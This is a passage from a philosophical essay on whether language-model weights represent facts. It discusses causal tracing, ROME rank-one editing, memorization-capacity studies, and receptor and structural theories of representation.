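3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one recorded activation, at one layer and one token, and let the model finish.

If restoring an activation brings back much of the probability of "Seattle", that activation matters for recalling the fact. Repeating the restoration run for every layer and token maps where the information passes.

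Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for ten attention layers. Attention mattered more in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to give its answer.

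Meng and colleagues also restored activations while keeping the feed-forward layers at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring them in higher layers kept most of its effect. They found no such contrast when they kept attention corrupted instead. They proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in a vector for the subject and output facts about it, which attention later carries to the end of the sentence. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a two-layer toy model, where tracing gave higher scores to the first feed-forward layer than to the second.

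Causal tracing intervenes on activations, so by itself it only shows where a fact passes through the network during recall. Meng and colleagues had to change the weights to test what is stored in them.

### Rank-one editing

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. It treats the whole matrix as a store of key-value pairs, like the two-fact matrix, whereas Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron as a separate memory.

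To move the Space Needle to Paris, Meng and colleagues first find its key. They run the model on the name after each of 50 short random pieces of text, and average the vectors that reach the matrix at the name's last token. Next they look for a value. They leave the weights alone and adjust the layer's output vector until the model predicts "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model would complete "Space Needle is a". Finally they change the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

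new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here W is the matrix, k is the key, and C summarises the keys in ordinary text, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia. Λ is proportional to the difference between the value they want and the value W currently returns. The change is an outer product of two vectors, or a rank-one matrix. C steers the change away from directions that other keys often use, so that it disturbs other memories as little as possible.

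The same method can change the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin in the two-fact matrix. The tower's key, (0.6, 0.8), retrieves Paris, (1, 1), and should retrieve Berlin, (1, −1), a difference of (0, −2). The two keys have length 1 and are at right angles, so C drops out and the change to the matrix is the outer product of (0, −2) and (0.6, 0.8).

| | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | (1.4, 0.2) | (0, 0) | (1.4, 0.2) |
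| Bottom row | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−1.2, −1.6) | (−1.4, −0.2) |

The tower's key now gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 and −1.4 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = −1, which stands for Berlin. The gate's key gives 1.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 1 and −1.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × (−0.6) = −1, so the gate's stored location is still Berlin, even though the edit changed two weights that help to store it.

So superposition doesn't stop someone from changing one fact without affecting others. The gate is unaffected because the keys are at right angles. If we make the same change to the matrix that also stores the Colosseum, the Colosseum's output shifts from (−2.4, 1.2) to (−2.4, 2.4), though the edit wasn't aimed at it. The model would still choose Rome. In a large model many keys overlap, so only experiments can show how selective an edit is.

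### How selective the edits are

Meng and colleagues built a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. Each came with rephrasings, which should also get the new answer, and prompts about similar subjects, which shouldn't. They measured how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on rephrasings, and how often the true answer remained more probable than the inserted one on prompts about similar subjects. They inserted one statement at a time, using 7,500 of them for GPT-2 XL.

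| Method, with scores in per cent | Edited statement | Rephrasings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Further training with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Rewriting selected "knowledge neurons" | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer to almost all the rephrasings, and its score on similar subjects fell by only 2.7 points. Further training of one layer also generalised fairly well, but the model then gave the new answer for many similar subjects too. Limiting the weight changes removed most of that damage, but also much of the generalisation. ROME did about as well in GPT-J, a larger model, scoring 99.1 per cent on rephrasings and 78.9 per cent on similar subjects, down from 83.0 per cent before editing.

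These scores only compare two answers. A model could pass by giving "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" while giving some third word a higher probability than both. The texts that the edited models wrote are more reassuring. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, the same mistake it had made before the edit. Fifteen volunteers tended to find ROME's texts more consistent with the inserted fact, but somewhat less fluent, than texts from models trained with limited weight changes.

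ROME also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a second edit. An edited model can therefore place the Space Needle in Paris and still name it as Seattle's landmark. We'd expect a person who changed one of these beliefs to change the other. Egan notes that nobody can really lose only one belief, because if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he can't currently be reached on it. ROME seems to change an association from a subject to an answer, which is less than a fact in the ordinary sense.

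### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact was

Edits in GPT-2 XL worked best on the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, and they generalised best at layer 18. Meng and colleagues saw this as confirming what tracing had suggested about where the model stores facts.

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, argue that a successful edit at the traced site doesn't by itself show that the fact is stored there. One success doesn't show that edits work better where tracing scores are higher, that the edit has to be made at that site, or that no other site would work better. They compared tracing with editing and found that where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

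The two-fact matrix shows how this could happen. Suppose it stays as it was, and the change, with rows (0, 0) and (−1.2, −1.6), goes into a second matrix that receives the same key and adds its output to the first's. The tower's key now gets (1, 1) from the first matrix and (0, −2) from the second. The sum is (1, −1), so the model answers "Berlin" although the original matrix still stores Paris. A transformer adds up the outputs of its layers in much the same way, so an edit in one layer can override a fact stored in another. The location of a successful edit therefore doesn't show where the original fact is stored.

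Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well, which makes it less likely that the fact has a single location. They based this partly on earlier work which found that changing the order of a transformer's layers makes little difference to its behaviour. If they are right, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can store the fact, but doesn't show that the fact was stored there before the edit. Researchers have since reported redundant retrieval paths in LLaMA and Qwen models, and such paths also make it harder to locate a single fact.

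The mathematics of the edit doesn't require the matrix to store facts already. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to three kinds of matrix in Mamba, a language model with a different design from a transformer, on the basis that any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory. Even in a matrix of random numbers, adding an outer product can make a chosen key return a chosen value. Successfully inserting a fact is therefore evidence of what a matrix can hold. The experiments that held feed-forward layers in their corrupted state are better evidence of what the model already used, but they point to a range of layers and not to particular weights.

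Other researchers have looked for facts in individual neurons. Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, trace this idea to the discovery that keys in feed-forward layers respond to patterns in text. Dai and colleagues (2022), who coined the term "knowledge neuron", made what Niu and colleagues call the ambitious claim that the keys and values also store facts, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. When Meng and colleagues rewrote the selected neurons in GPT-2 XL, it made little difference. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent without an edit. The method may work better in BERT, the earlier kind of model on which Dai and colleagues demonstrated it. But the poor result in GPT-2 XL is what we'd expect if each fact involves many neurons that are also involved in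 many other facts.

### Locations, directions and separate changes

Someone who claims to have found a fact in a model's weights may mean that the fact has a location, that it has a direction in weight space, or that it can be changed without changing others. These claims are easy to confuse, and some have better evidence than others.

A fact's location would be a set of weights that hold that fact and little else. Tracing gives only coarse support for such locations, because the middle feed-forward layers serve facts about every sort of subject. There is much better evidence that researchers can change one fact alone, if "fact" means an association in one direction and "alone" allows slight damage to facts about similar subjects.

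Weight space has one dimension for each weight, so any change to the weights is a movement in some direction. Moving the tower from Paris to Berlin added the rows (0, 0) and (−1.2, −1.6). Moving it from Paris to Rome would add (−1.2, −1.6) and (0, 0). These are different directions, but in both cases every row is a multiple of the tower's key. Edits to the tower's location all change the matrix's output for that key, but not for any vector at right angles to it.

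The way a matrix responds to one key is the best candidate so far for the vehicle of a single fact. This response is spread over all the weights, differs from the response to other keys, and can be edited separately. It also comes close to the hidden encoding that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would undermine their argument. Their point about what different networks have in common still has some force, because two models will generally use different keys for the tower. But each model turns its own vector for the tower into its own vector for Paris, and if Egan is right about genes, this common role may be enough.

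But a matrix responds to every key, including keys the network doesn't use, such as (1, 0) in the two-fact matrix. So a matrix doesn't represent a fact just because we can edit its response to a key separately.

ROME also needs a researcher to choose a fact in advance. In parameter decomposition, researchers instead split a trained network's weights into a sum of simpler components and then examine what each one does. There are endless ways to split the weights, so they need a rule for choosing between them. One reasonable rule is that each input should need as few components as possible. If we split the two-fact matrix into a tower part and a gate part, each key needs only one part, because the other contributes nothing, whereas if we split it into its left and right columns, each key needs both. For the inputs that the network actually receives, the rule therefore selects the split that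 matches the facts.

With the Colosseum added, there are three keys in two dimensions, and the rule no longer gives a clear answer. Any component that responds to the tower's key must also respond to at least one of the others. Trained language models seem to store many more facts than their layers have dimensions. Decomposition may therefore isolate a mechanism that many facts share more easily than a single fact.

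Another approach uses the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Suppose researchers shift the weights in a direction that matters only for the Eiffel Tower's location. Predictions get worse only in the few texts that mention it, so the average loss over a large collection hardly rises. A shift in a direction that matters for grammar makes predictions worse almost everywhere. How sharply the average loss curves upwards in a given direction can therefore help separate memorised details from general abilities. But it can't identify a particular fact, because directions for thousands of other rarely mentioned facts, and directions the model doesn't use at all, would look equally flat.

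### More than one kind of vehicle

The search so far rests on the assumption that a fact has one vehicle. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues against looking for a single kind of vehicle, or a single format, in a neural network. Natural languages have words that refer to objects, sentences that can be true or false, and separate ways to mark assertions and questions. The brain also seems to use several formats. In transformers, Mallory counts directions in activation space as one kind of vehicle, and the distances between activations that an attention head computes as another. He also distinguishes the content stored in a network's weights from the content of its activations.

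This distinction makes the mismatch between tracing and editing less puzzling. Tracing finds the activations that matter while the model recalls a fact, and editing finds weights that alter the answer when changed. If a fact has one vehicle in the weights and another in the activations, we have no reason to expect both methods to point to the same layer. A fact may even have several vehicles among the weights, some in feed-forward layers and some in attention layers.

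A drawback of allowing many kinds of vehicle is that it becomes easier to call almost anything in the network a vehicle. Mallory assumes that networks can come to represent things, so his proposal can't show that weights do. He does set a limit, at least for representations that work by having the same structure as what they represent. A relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network uses it. Distances between activations pass this test because attention heads compare activations directly. To show that a relation among weights passes, researchers would have to find an operation that uses it.

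## Receptor accounts and the information that weights carry

If a matrix's response to one key is the vehicle of a fact, something must still make that response about the Eiffel Tower. The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever it reliably occurs with. Neuroscientists rely on this idea when they say that a brain cell represents whatever makes it fire most, as do connectionists when they say that a hidden unit represents the inputs that activate it. Philosophers call such states receptors.

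### Indication and recruitment

Dretske's theory is the usual starting point, and its basic notion is indication. As Facchin formulates it, a state V indicates a target T if T is more probable given V than it is otherwise:

P(T | V) > P(T)

Suppose it rains on three days in ten, but on eight in ten of the days when a barometer reads low. A low reading then raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.8, so it indicates rain, though neither has to cause the other. Dretske's original definition was stricter and required the probability of the indicated condition, given the state that indicates it, to be 1. Under that definition, a state that occurs with dogs and occasionally with badly lit horses would indicate only "a dog or a badly lit horse". The looser definition, which requires only a raised probability, lets the state indicate dogs, but it also seems to let the state indicate badly lit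 horses if the state makes those more probable too.

Almost everything indicates something, so Dretske adds that the system must have recruited the state because of what it indicates. Stich illustrates this with a rat in a cage where pressing a bar brings food when a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, and conditioning links that state to pressing the bar. The state then causes the pressing because of what it indicates, and so acquires the function of indicating that the light is on. On Dretske's theory, it now represents that the light is on and counts as a belief, or at least a primitive version of one.

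### What weights indicate

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers questions, so they carry no information about which question it is answering. If one user in a thousand asks about the Eiffel Tower, the probability that the current question is about the tower is 0.001, and learning that a certain weight is 0.5 does not change that.

Weights vary between training runs. In the two-fact matrix, a text that places the tower in Paris gives the bottom row (−0.2, 1.4), and a text that places it in Berlin gives (−1.4, −0.2). If both texts were equally likely beforehand, finding the first row would raise the probability of the Paris text from 0.5 to 1. Someone who knows the keys, and knows that the rest of the training was the same, can therefore tell from the row which text was used. In real networks, whose final weights also depend on their random starting values, a single weight carries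 almost no information about the tower, and any information about it is carried by many weights jointly.

Weights can carry information about a model's training even though the model has only one past, just as a narrow ring in a tree's trunk can indicate a dry year. One could object that these probabilities then depend on which imaginary training runs an observer chooses to consider, but the same objection would apply to the tree. Weights are more like the tree ring than the rat's brain state, because they are a trace of something that is over, while the rat's brain state changes as the light goes on and off.

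The tower affects the weights only through text, which weakens what the weights indicate about the tower. Suppose a building is equally likely to be in Paris or Berlin, a guidebook is right 90% of the time, and a model trained on it gives the guidebook's answer 95% of the time, whichever city that is. If the weights lead to the answer "Paris", the guidebook said Paris with probability 0.95, and the building is in Paris with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The weights therefore indicate what the guidebook said more strongly than where the building is. As long as text is the only route from the world to the weights, the weights can't carry more information about the world than about the text.

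### How many bits a weight can store

Researchers have measured, in bits, how much information a network's weights carry about its training text. One bit is enough to identify one of two equally likely options, and identifying one of 200 equally likely cities takes about 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, whose birth dates, universities, employers and other details they chose at random. Each person's details contained about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. Because the details were random, no network could work one out from another. They measured how much probability a trained network gave to the correct names and details, ignoring the surrounding words, and used this to calculate the minimum number of bits its weights would need to store to do that well.

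Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random sequences instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every token carried 11 bits. If a trained network gives the correct next token a probability of one half, a code based on its predictions needs 1 bit for that token, and the other 10 count as memorised. The researchers enlarged the training set until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising, and took that maximum as the network's capacity.

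Later work has used variants of both methods. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-token method to a small language model and to adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. As a check, they scored sequences that were not in the training data and found less than a quarter of a bit per sequence. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that could recall all of a set of random facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured memory for random labels.

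| Work | What the network memorised | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | About 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, LoRA adapters on the same small model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
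| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, in sets of 1,560 or more | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.785 |

The amount of training explains part of the spread. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure halves when the network sees each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, and Tan and colleagues' measurements were 14 to 34 per cent lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. The method of counting also matters. A network that learns biographies must also learn the sentences around the facts, which Allen-Zhu and Li don't count, whereas in experiments with random tokens every token counts. Basareh and colleagues require perfect recall, while Morris and colleagues give credit for partial memory. Numerical precision matters less than one might expect. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised Morris and colleagues' average capacity only from 3.51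 to 3.83 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li could round trained weights to 8 bits without losing facts, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

Basareh and colleagues dispute the common view that the number of facts a network can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights. One of their networks needed only 4,617 weights for 49,920 facts, not counting the embedding table, which holds a vector for each entity and relation. But those weights can't have held the facts by themselves, because even at 32 bits each they can hold only about 148,000 bits, and the facts amount to about 700,000. Most of the information must be in the table, which contained 99 per cent of the network's weights.

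*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two best-known estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, and uses the link between size and stored facts to estimate the size of models from the outside. The range is probably a better description of what a network can store under good conditions than of what a commercial model does store. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network on one part useful text to seven parts junk, showing it each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

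### Why bits do not give content

These experiments leave little doubt that weights carry information about the training text. But the number of bits measures only how far the weights narrow down the possibilities. If a network learns that an invented woman was born in Princeton, one of 200 possible cities, it stores 7.6 bits about her birthplace. It would store the same number if the text had named any of the other cities, and false text can supply as many bits as true text. Because the people in that experiment are invented, the weights carry information about the text but not about anyone's life. Some of the highest figures in the table come from random tokens, which aren't about anything.

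Capacity also does not depend on whether a network has learned anything about language. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on a frozen network of random weights and let it adjust the overall scale of the output. The adapter stored 3.23 bits per trained weight, slightly more than the same adapter stored on a network trained on Wikipedia text.

Morris and colleagues define memorisation as mutual information between the data and the trained weights. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the data carry as much information about the weights as the weights carry about the data. Representation isn't symmetrical (a guidebook represents Paris, but Paris doesn't represent the guidebook), so it can't be the same thing as mutual information.

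Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show how a system can store enough bits to recognise a fact without storing enough to state it. They consider a system that has to separate known facts from a far larger number of plausible falsehoods. They prove that if the system accepts every fact and wrongly accepts one falsehood in 1,000, it needs at least about 10 bits per fact, however long a statement of the fact would be. They also prove that when memory is limited, the system minimises its expected loss by being confident about all the facts and some falsehoods. It would then affirm those falsehoods just as it affirms the facts, although nobody had put them in.

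### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske's theory requires a history of recruitment as well as information. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause involved in such a history. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the computer's hardware and programming are structuring causes. He uses the distinction to argue that facts about representation can be structuring causes of behaviour even though biological events trigger it. In the rat, a brain state triggers each press of the bar, but what that state indicated explains why conditioning connected it to pressing the bar.

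When a model answers "Paris", the trigger is the question, together with the activations it produces. The weights were already in place and are more like the computer's programming, which makes them structuring causes. Dretske also defines structuring causes as events, and by that definition the structuring cause is the training, which left the weights as its lasting result. Under either definition, the weights help explain why a question about the tower leads to "Paris".

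But in Dretske's theory the rat's brain state acquires the content, and the connection that conditioning built does not. In a language model, the nearest counterpart to that brain state is the activation vector for the tower, which occurs when the text mentions the tower, and the counterpart to the connection is the weights. If we follow the example closely, the vector represents something and the weights explain what the vector does.

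One could extend the theory to connections. *Structural Content* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022) argues that connections installed by a learning history carry content. An agent doesn't explicitly use that content when reasoning, but the content helps explain the agent's behaviour, and the physical state that carries it helps cause that behaviour. This fits language models well. The best short explanation of why a model outputs "Paris" is that its training text contained that answer, and the text still has that effect through the weights.

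Still, the explanation may need only the content of the text. The shape of an old shoe carries information about its owner's foot, and the history of wear explains why the shoe fits, but the shoe doesn't represent the foot. Similarly, training on text about the tower produced weights that yield the right answer, but the weights themselves may not be about the tower.

### Whether weights pass as receptors

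Weights also have trouble meeting the recruitment condition. The rat's brain state indicated the light before conditioning gave it a function. A network's weights start out random and indicate nothing about the text. They gain that information only as training sets their values, so training can't have selected them for what they indicated.

A defender might reply that the weights already carry information about the text halfway through training, and that further training tends to preserve values that help with prediction. The defender might also reply that selection can happen after training. Facchin notes that philosophers usually accept deliberate design as a form of recruitment, and a company that trains several models and keeps the one with the most accurate answers has chosen its weights partly for what they indicate. This second reply seems right, but it applies to the weights as a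 whole. It doesn't give any particular pattern of weights the function of indicating where the tower is, unless the company's test depended on that fact.

Even if training recruits weights, it mostly recruits them for matching text. A model trained only on guidebooks that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would predict their text better by answering "Rome" than "Paris". Its weights would be doing what training selected them to do, so it would be hard to call them wrong. Developers often train models further on answers that people have checked, which rewards accuracy about the world more directly. On Dretske's theory, this later training more plausibly makes the weights represent the tower.

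Weights therefore fail as receptors during use. Across training runs they meet the indication condition, but it is doubtful that they meet the recruitment condition. Meeting both would do little to show that weights represent facts, because critics regard receptors themselves as causal mediators, like the firing pin. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who held that adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity because its function is to ready the body for them. Morgan sees no more reason to call this function representational than to call filtering blood representational. Training readies a network for questions about the Eiffel Tower in much the same sense, so by Morgan's reasoning that readiness alone is no reason to call the weights representations.

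If weights don't meet a receptor account's conditions, that doesn't settle whether they represent facts either. Receptor accounts suit detectors, which respond to what is present now, but a stored fact has to stay the same whatever is present, as the facts in a guidebook do.

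## Structural accounts and whether weights resemble what they are about

Maps, like guidebooks, store facts, and structural accounts of representation take maps as their model. On these accounts, an inner structure represents something if relations among its parts mirror relations in that thing and the system uses the match. Even Ramsey, who denies that receptors are representations, accepts that inner models of this kind are. If a network's weights mirrored the layout of Paris as a street map does, that would be a good answer to the job description challenge.

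### Structural similarity and Gładziejewski's conditions

Suppose someone draws three dots on a sheet of paper, with Berlin's at the top, Paris's below it and Rome's at the bottom. The dots look nothing like cities, but one dot is higher on the page than another exactly when its city is further north. This kind of match is a structural similarity. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, defines it for a set of vehicles v with a relation V, and a set of things h with a relation H. The two sets correspond if some function f assigns a thing to each vehicle, leaving no thing out, so that for every pair of vehicles

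V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

In the example, f assigns each dot its city, V is "higher on the page than" and H is "further north than". If we swap the Paris and Rome dots, the formula fails for that pair. The two relations need not be the same kind, so heights on a page could also mirror temperatures or dates.

Similarity alone is far too common to make anything a representation. Three sisters in order of age mirror the three cities in order of latitude, but they don't represent them. Like mutual information, similarity also runs in both directions. The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski therefore adds further conditions, and Facchin regards the result as the most demanding structural account available. It has four conditions:

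1. The vehicle is structurally similar to its target.
2. The system exploits this similarity to guide its actions towards the target.
3. The vehicle is detachable from the target, so the system can use it without being in causal contact with the target.
4. The system can detect when the vehicle is wrong.

A traveller using a city map meets all four conditions. Distances on the map match distances in the city, and the traveller uses them to choose the shortest route. The traveller can plan the route before visiting the city, and will conclude that the map is inaccurate if it keeps leading the wrong way. The condition about action also removes the symmetry, because people use the map to get around the city, not the reverse.

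Weights easily meet the detachability condition. A model can answer a question about the Eiffel Tower without any current contact with it, and would give the same answer if the tower had collapsed this morning. The error condition is harder to meet. Training checks the weights against text rather than against Paris, and it adjusts huge numbers of them slightly without establishing which were wrong. Even this check normally stops when training ends. Facchin keeps the error condition but grants that nobody has yet explained why a representation would need to meet it. Whether weights count as structural representations therefore depends mostly on whether they resemble what they are about and whether the network exploits that resemblance.

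### Why one fact has little structure to mirror

In the two-fact matrix, the Eiffel Tower's contribution consisted of two rows, each (0.6, 0.8). These numbers have only a minimal structural similarity to the fact. The tower's key retrieves the value for Paris, and the tower is in Paris, so there are two items and one relation on each side. The same contribution would match the Brandenburg Gate and Berlin, or a spoon and its drawer, equally well, so its structure doesn't make it about the tower.

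A match is much less likely to be a coincidence when it covers a larger body of related facts. Suppose four items in a network mirror which stations on a metro line are next to each other. Of the 24 ways to pair the items with the stations, only the correct pairing and its reverse preserve all the facts about neighbours. With ten stations there are 3,628,800 pairings, and still only two work. A metro network, a family or a calendar has a great deal of structure to match, while a monument and its city have almost none.

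Facts about monuments do have some structure when taken together. The keys for the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and Notre-Dame all retrieve Paris, so "retrieves the same value as" mirrors "is in the same city as". But a network can answer each question from its own key and never use that relation. Facchin discusses a similar case from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which vervet monkeys have three alarm calls for three predators, and the order of the calls by pitch happens to match the order of the predators by height. If the monkeys respond to each call separately, they don't exploit the match, and Shea concludes that the pitches don't represent heights. By the same reasoning, a store of separate facts about monuments would not represent the relation "is in the same city as" through its matching structure.

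### What the connections could mirror

Weights might also contribute to a structural similarity as relations between vehicles instead of as the vehicles themselves. Artiga describes bees that learn to expect nectar from yellow flowers. One state in the bee's brain corresponds to yellow, another to nectar, and the strength of the connection between them corresponds to the causal link between yellow and nectar. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, the bees there will learn to associate pink with nectar, and will do badly once the paint has gone. Bees near a field of sunflowers will do better because their connection matches a lasting link. On this model, the vectors for the tower and for Paris would correspond to the tower and the city, and the weights that turn the first vector into the second would correspond to the relation "is in".

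Defenders of structural accounts favour the example of place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Each place cell is most active when the animal is in a particular place. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other strongly, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the surroundings. In several models of route planning, an animal's brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal before the animal moves. The cells need not be laid out like a map, and Artiga notes that neighbouring place cells are no more likely than others to stand for neighbouring places.

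Gładziejewski takes his notion of similarity from a 2004 paper by the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. In a 2006 paper, they argued that connection weights can themselves represent a network's task domain, and supported this by analysing the weights of simulated networks. The general idea was already common among connectionists, and Morgan thinks it has some claim to being their official view of how trained networks work. But Facchin notes that several writers base the resemblance on how a network responds to its inputs, not on how it is physically built. If these writers are right, the representation lies in the responses, and the weights only produce them.

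Artiga, like Mallory, asks for evidence that the network uses the relations among its vehicles. The network should perform worse if those relations matched the world less well and everything else stayed the same. Following Shea, Artiga also considers a stricter definition, on which some component of the system must be sensitive to the relation between the vehicles. The bees probably fail it, because the connection carries a signal from one state to the other but nothing else in the bee responds to its strength. A matrix that turns the tower's vector into the vector for Paris also seems to fail, because the rest of the model responds to the matrix's weights only through its output.

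### Embedding tables and Hinton's family trees

The embedding table is a more promising place to look for resemblance. It has one row of weights for each token, and the model starts processing a token by looking up its row. Later layers compare and combine these rows, so the relations between them can affect what the model does.

Hinton's family-tree network of 1986 is an early example. He trained it on facts about 24 people in two families, one English and one Italian, whose trees had the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as "father", the network had to name the relative. Each person had one input unit, and these units all fed into a layer of only six units, so the weights leaving a person's unit were equivalent to a row in an embedding table. The inputs did not encode anyone's age or position in the tree, but the network learned weights that grouped people by generation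 and by branch of the family. It could use this grouping to answer some questions that Hinton had left out of the training set.

It is reasonable to say that the weights in this example mirrored a structure and that the network used it. But the example also shows a limit of structural accounts. The two family trees had the same shape, so whatever mirrored the English family's relationships mirrored the Italian family's equally well. A row of weights concerned one person rather than that person's Italian counterpart because Hinton chose which input unit stood for whom. Nobody makes that choice for a language model, so the connection between a row and a thing must come from how people use the corresponding word.

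### Separate associations or a geometry

Researchers have recently asked whether modern networks also arrange what they memorise in this way. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two ways of storing the same facts. In an associative memory, each item has an arbitrary vector, and a separate matrix stores which items go together, as in the two-fact matrix. In a geometric memory, training has moved the vectors of related items closer together, so the vectors themselves store which items are related.

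Suppose a network learns only which stations are next to each other on a metro line with stops A, B, C and D. An associative memory could give the stations vectors at right angles to each other and add up one outer product for each pair of neighbours. A geometric memory could instead give them unit vectors at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees and score each pair of stations by the dot product of their vectors.

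| Pair of stations | Stops apart | Score from separate associations | Score from the geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both memories give A's neighbour the highest score among the other stations. The associative memory treats C and D alike, but the geometric memory places C nearer to A than D is, even though no training example mentioned A and C together. The geometric memory is less exact, because a station that isn't a neighbour can still score 0.5.

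The associative memory also has structure. Its matrix gives a high score to a pair exactly when the two stations are neighbours, which satisfies Artiga's formula. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe such a matrix as a rotated version of the table that lists which items are connected. So both memories resemble the metro line, but one mirrors more of it than the other.

### The path-star experiments

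To find out which kind of memory networks form, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a star-shaped graph, with many arms of equal length extending from a central node. They trained a transformer on individual links, in both directions, until it had memorised the whole graph. They also gave it the node at the end of an arm and trained it to produce the path from the centre to that node. The first step is the hard part, because a network that stores separate links can only choose the right arm by tracing the path back from the end, one link at a time, without writing down the steps in between. With arms of up to ten links, there are so many possible chains of steps that learning the right one from the final answer alone should be extremely difficult.

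The transformer learned the task anyway. On graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, the researchers trained it on the first step for three quarters of the arms and tested it on the rest, where it had seen the links but never the path. It chose the right first step with up to 100 per cent accuracy, and Mamba also succeeded. Earlier researchers had found that models fail at the same task, even on tiny graphs, when they read a new graph in the prompt and so can't build it into their weights.

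The embeddings suggest how the networks did it. The vector for the end of an arm was closer to the vector for the first node on that arm than to the vectors for the first nodes of other arms, so the networks could choose the first step with a single comparison instead of a long chain of lookups. When the researchers kept the embeddings frozen, which prevented this arrangement from forming, the models failed. This comes close to the evidence Artiga asks for, because the models lacked the ability without these relations among the vectors. But freezing the embeddings changes the whole course of training, so the test differs somewhat from weakening the similarity in a network that has already learned the task.

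It is still unclear why the geometry forms. It appeared even when the researchers trained networks only on the links, without asking them to find paths. The networks had enough capacity to store the associations separately, and the same designs could memorise small graphs that way when their embeddings were frozen. Separate associations were also quicker to learn, taking about two training steps on one small graph, compared with about 100 for the geometry. The researchers estimate that, for sparse graphs such as the star, separate associations need at most twice as much storage as the geometry. A much simpler network, with nothing between its input and output embeddings, formed an even cleaner geometry. The researchers conjecture that a transformer's memory is a mixture of geometry and separate associations.

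### Whether the geometry is in the weights

In these experiments the geometry is in the token embeddings, which are weights. When the model processes a token, it copies the token's embedding into its activations, so relations among the embeddings also hold among the activations. In most of the network, by contrast, a pattern in the activations needn't match any pattern in the weights that produce them.

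Every node in the star graph was a single token, but the name of an ordinary landmark, such as "Eiffel Tower", usually takes several, so there may be no row for the tower. Its vector forms only after the model has combined the tokens. Noroozizadeh and colleagues allow that a geometry could lie in a later layer, and they still count it as geometric memory. The difference matters here because, if the vectors for landmarks form a map only while the model is processing text, the weights produce a map but need not be one.

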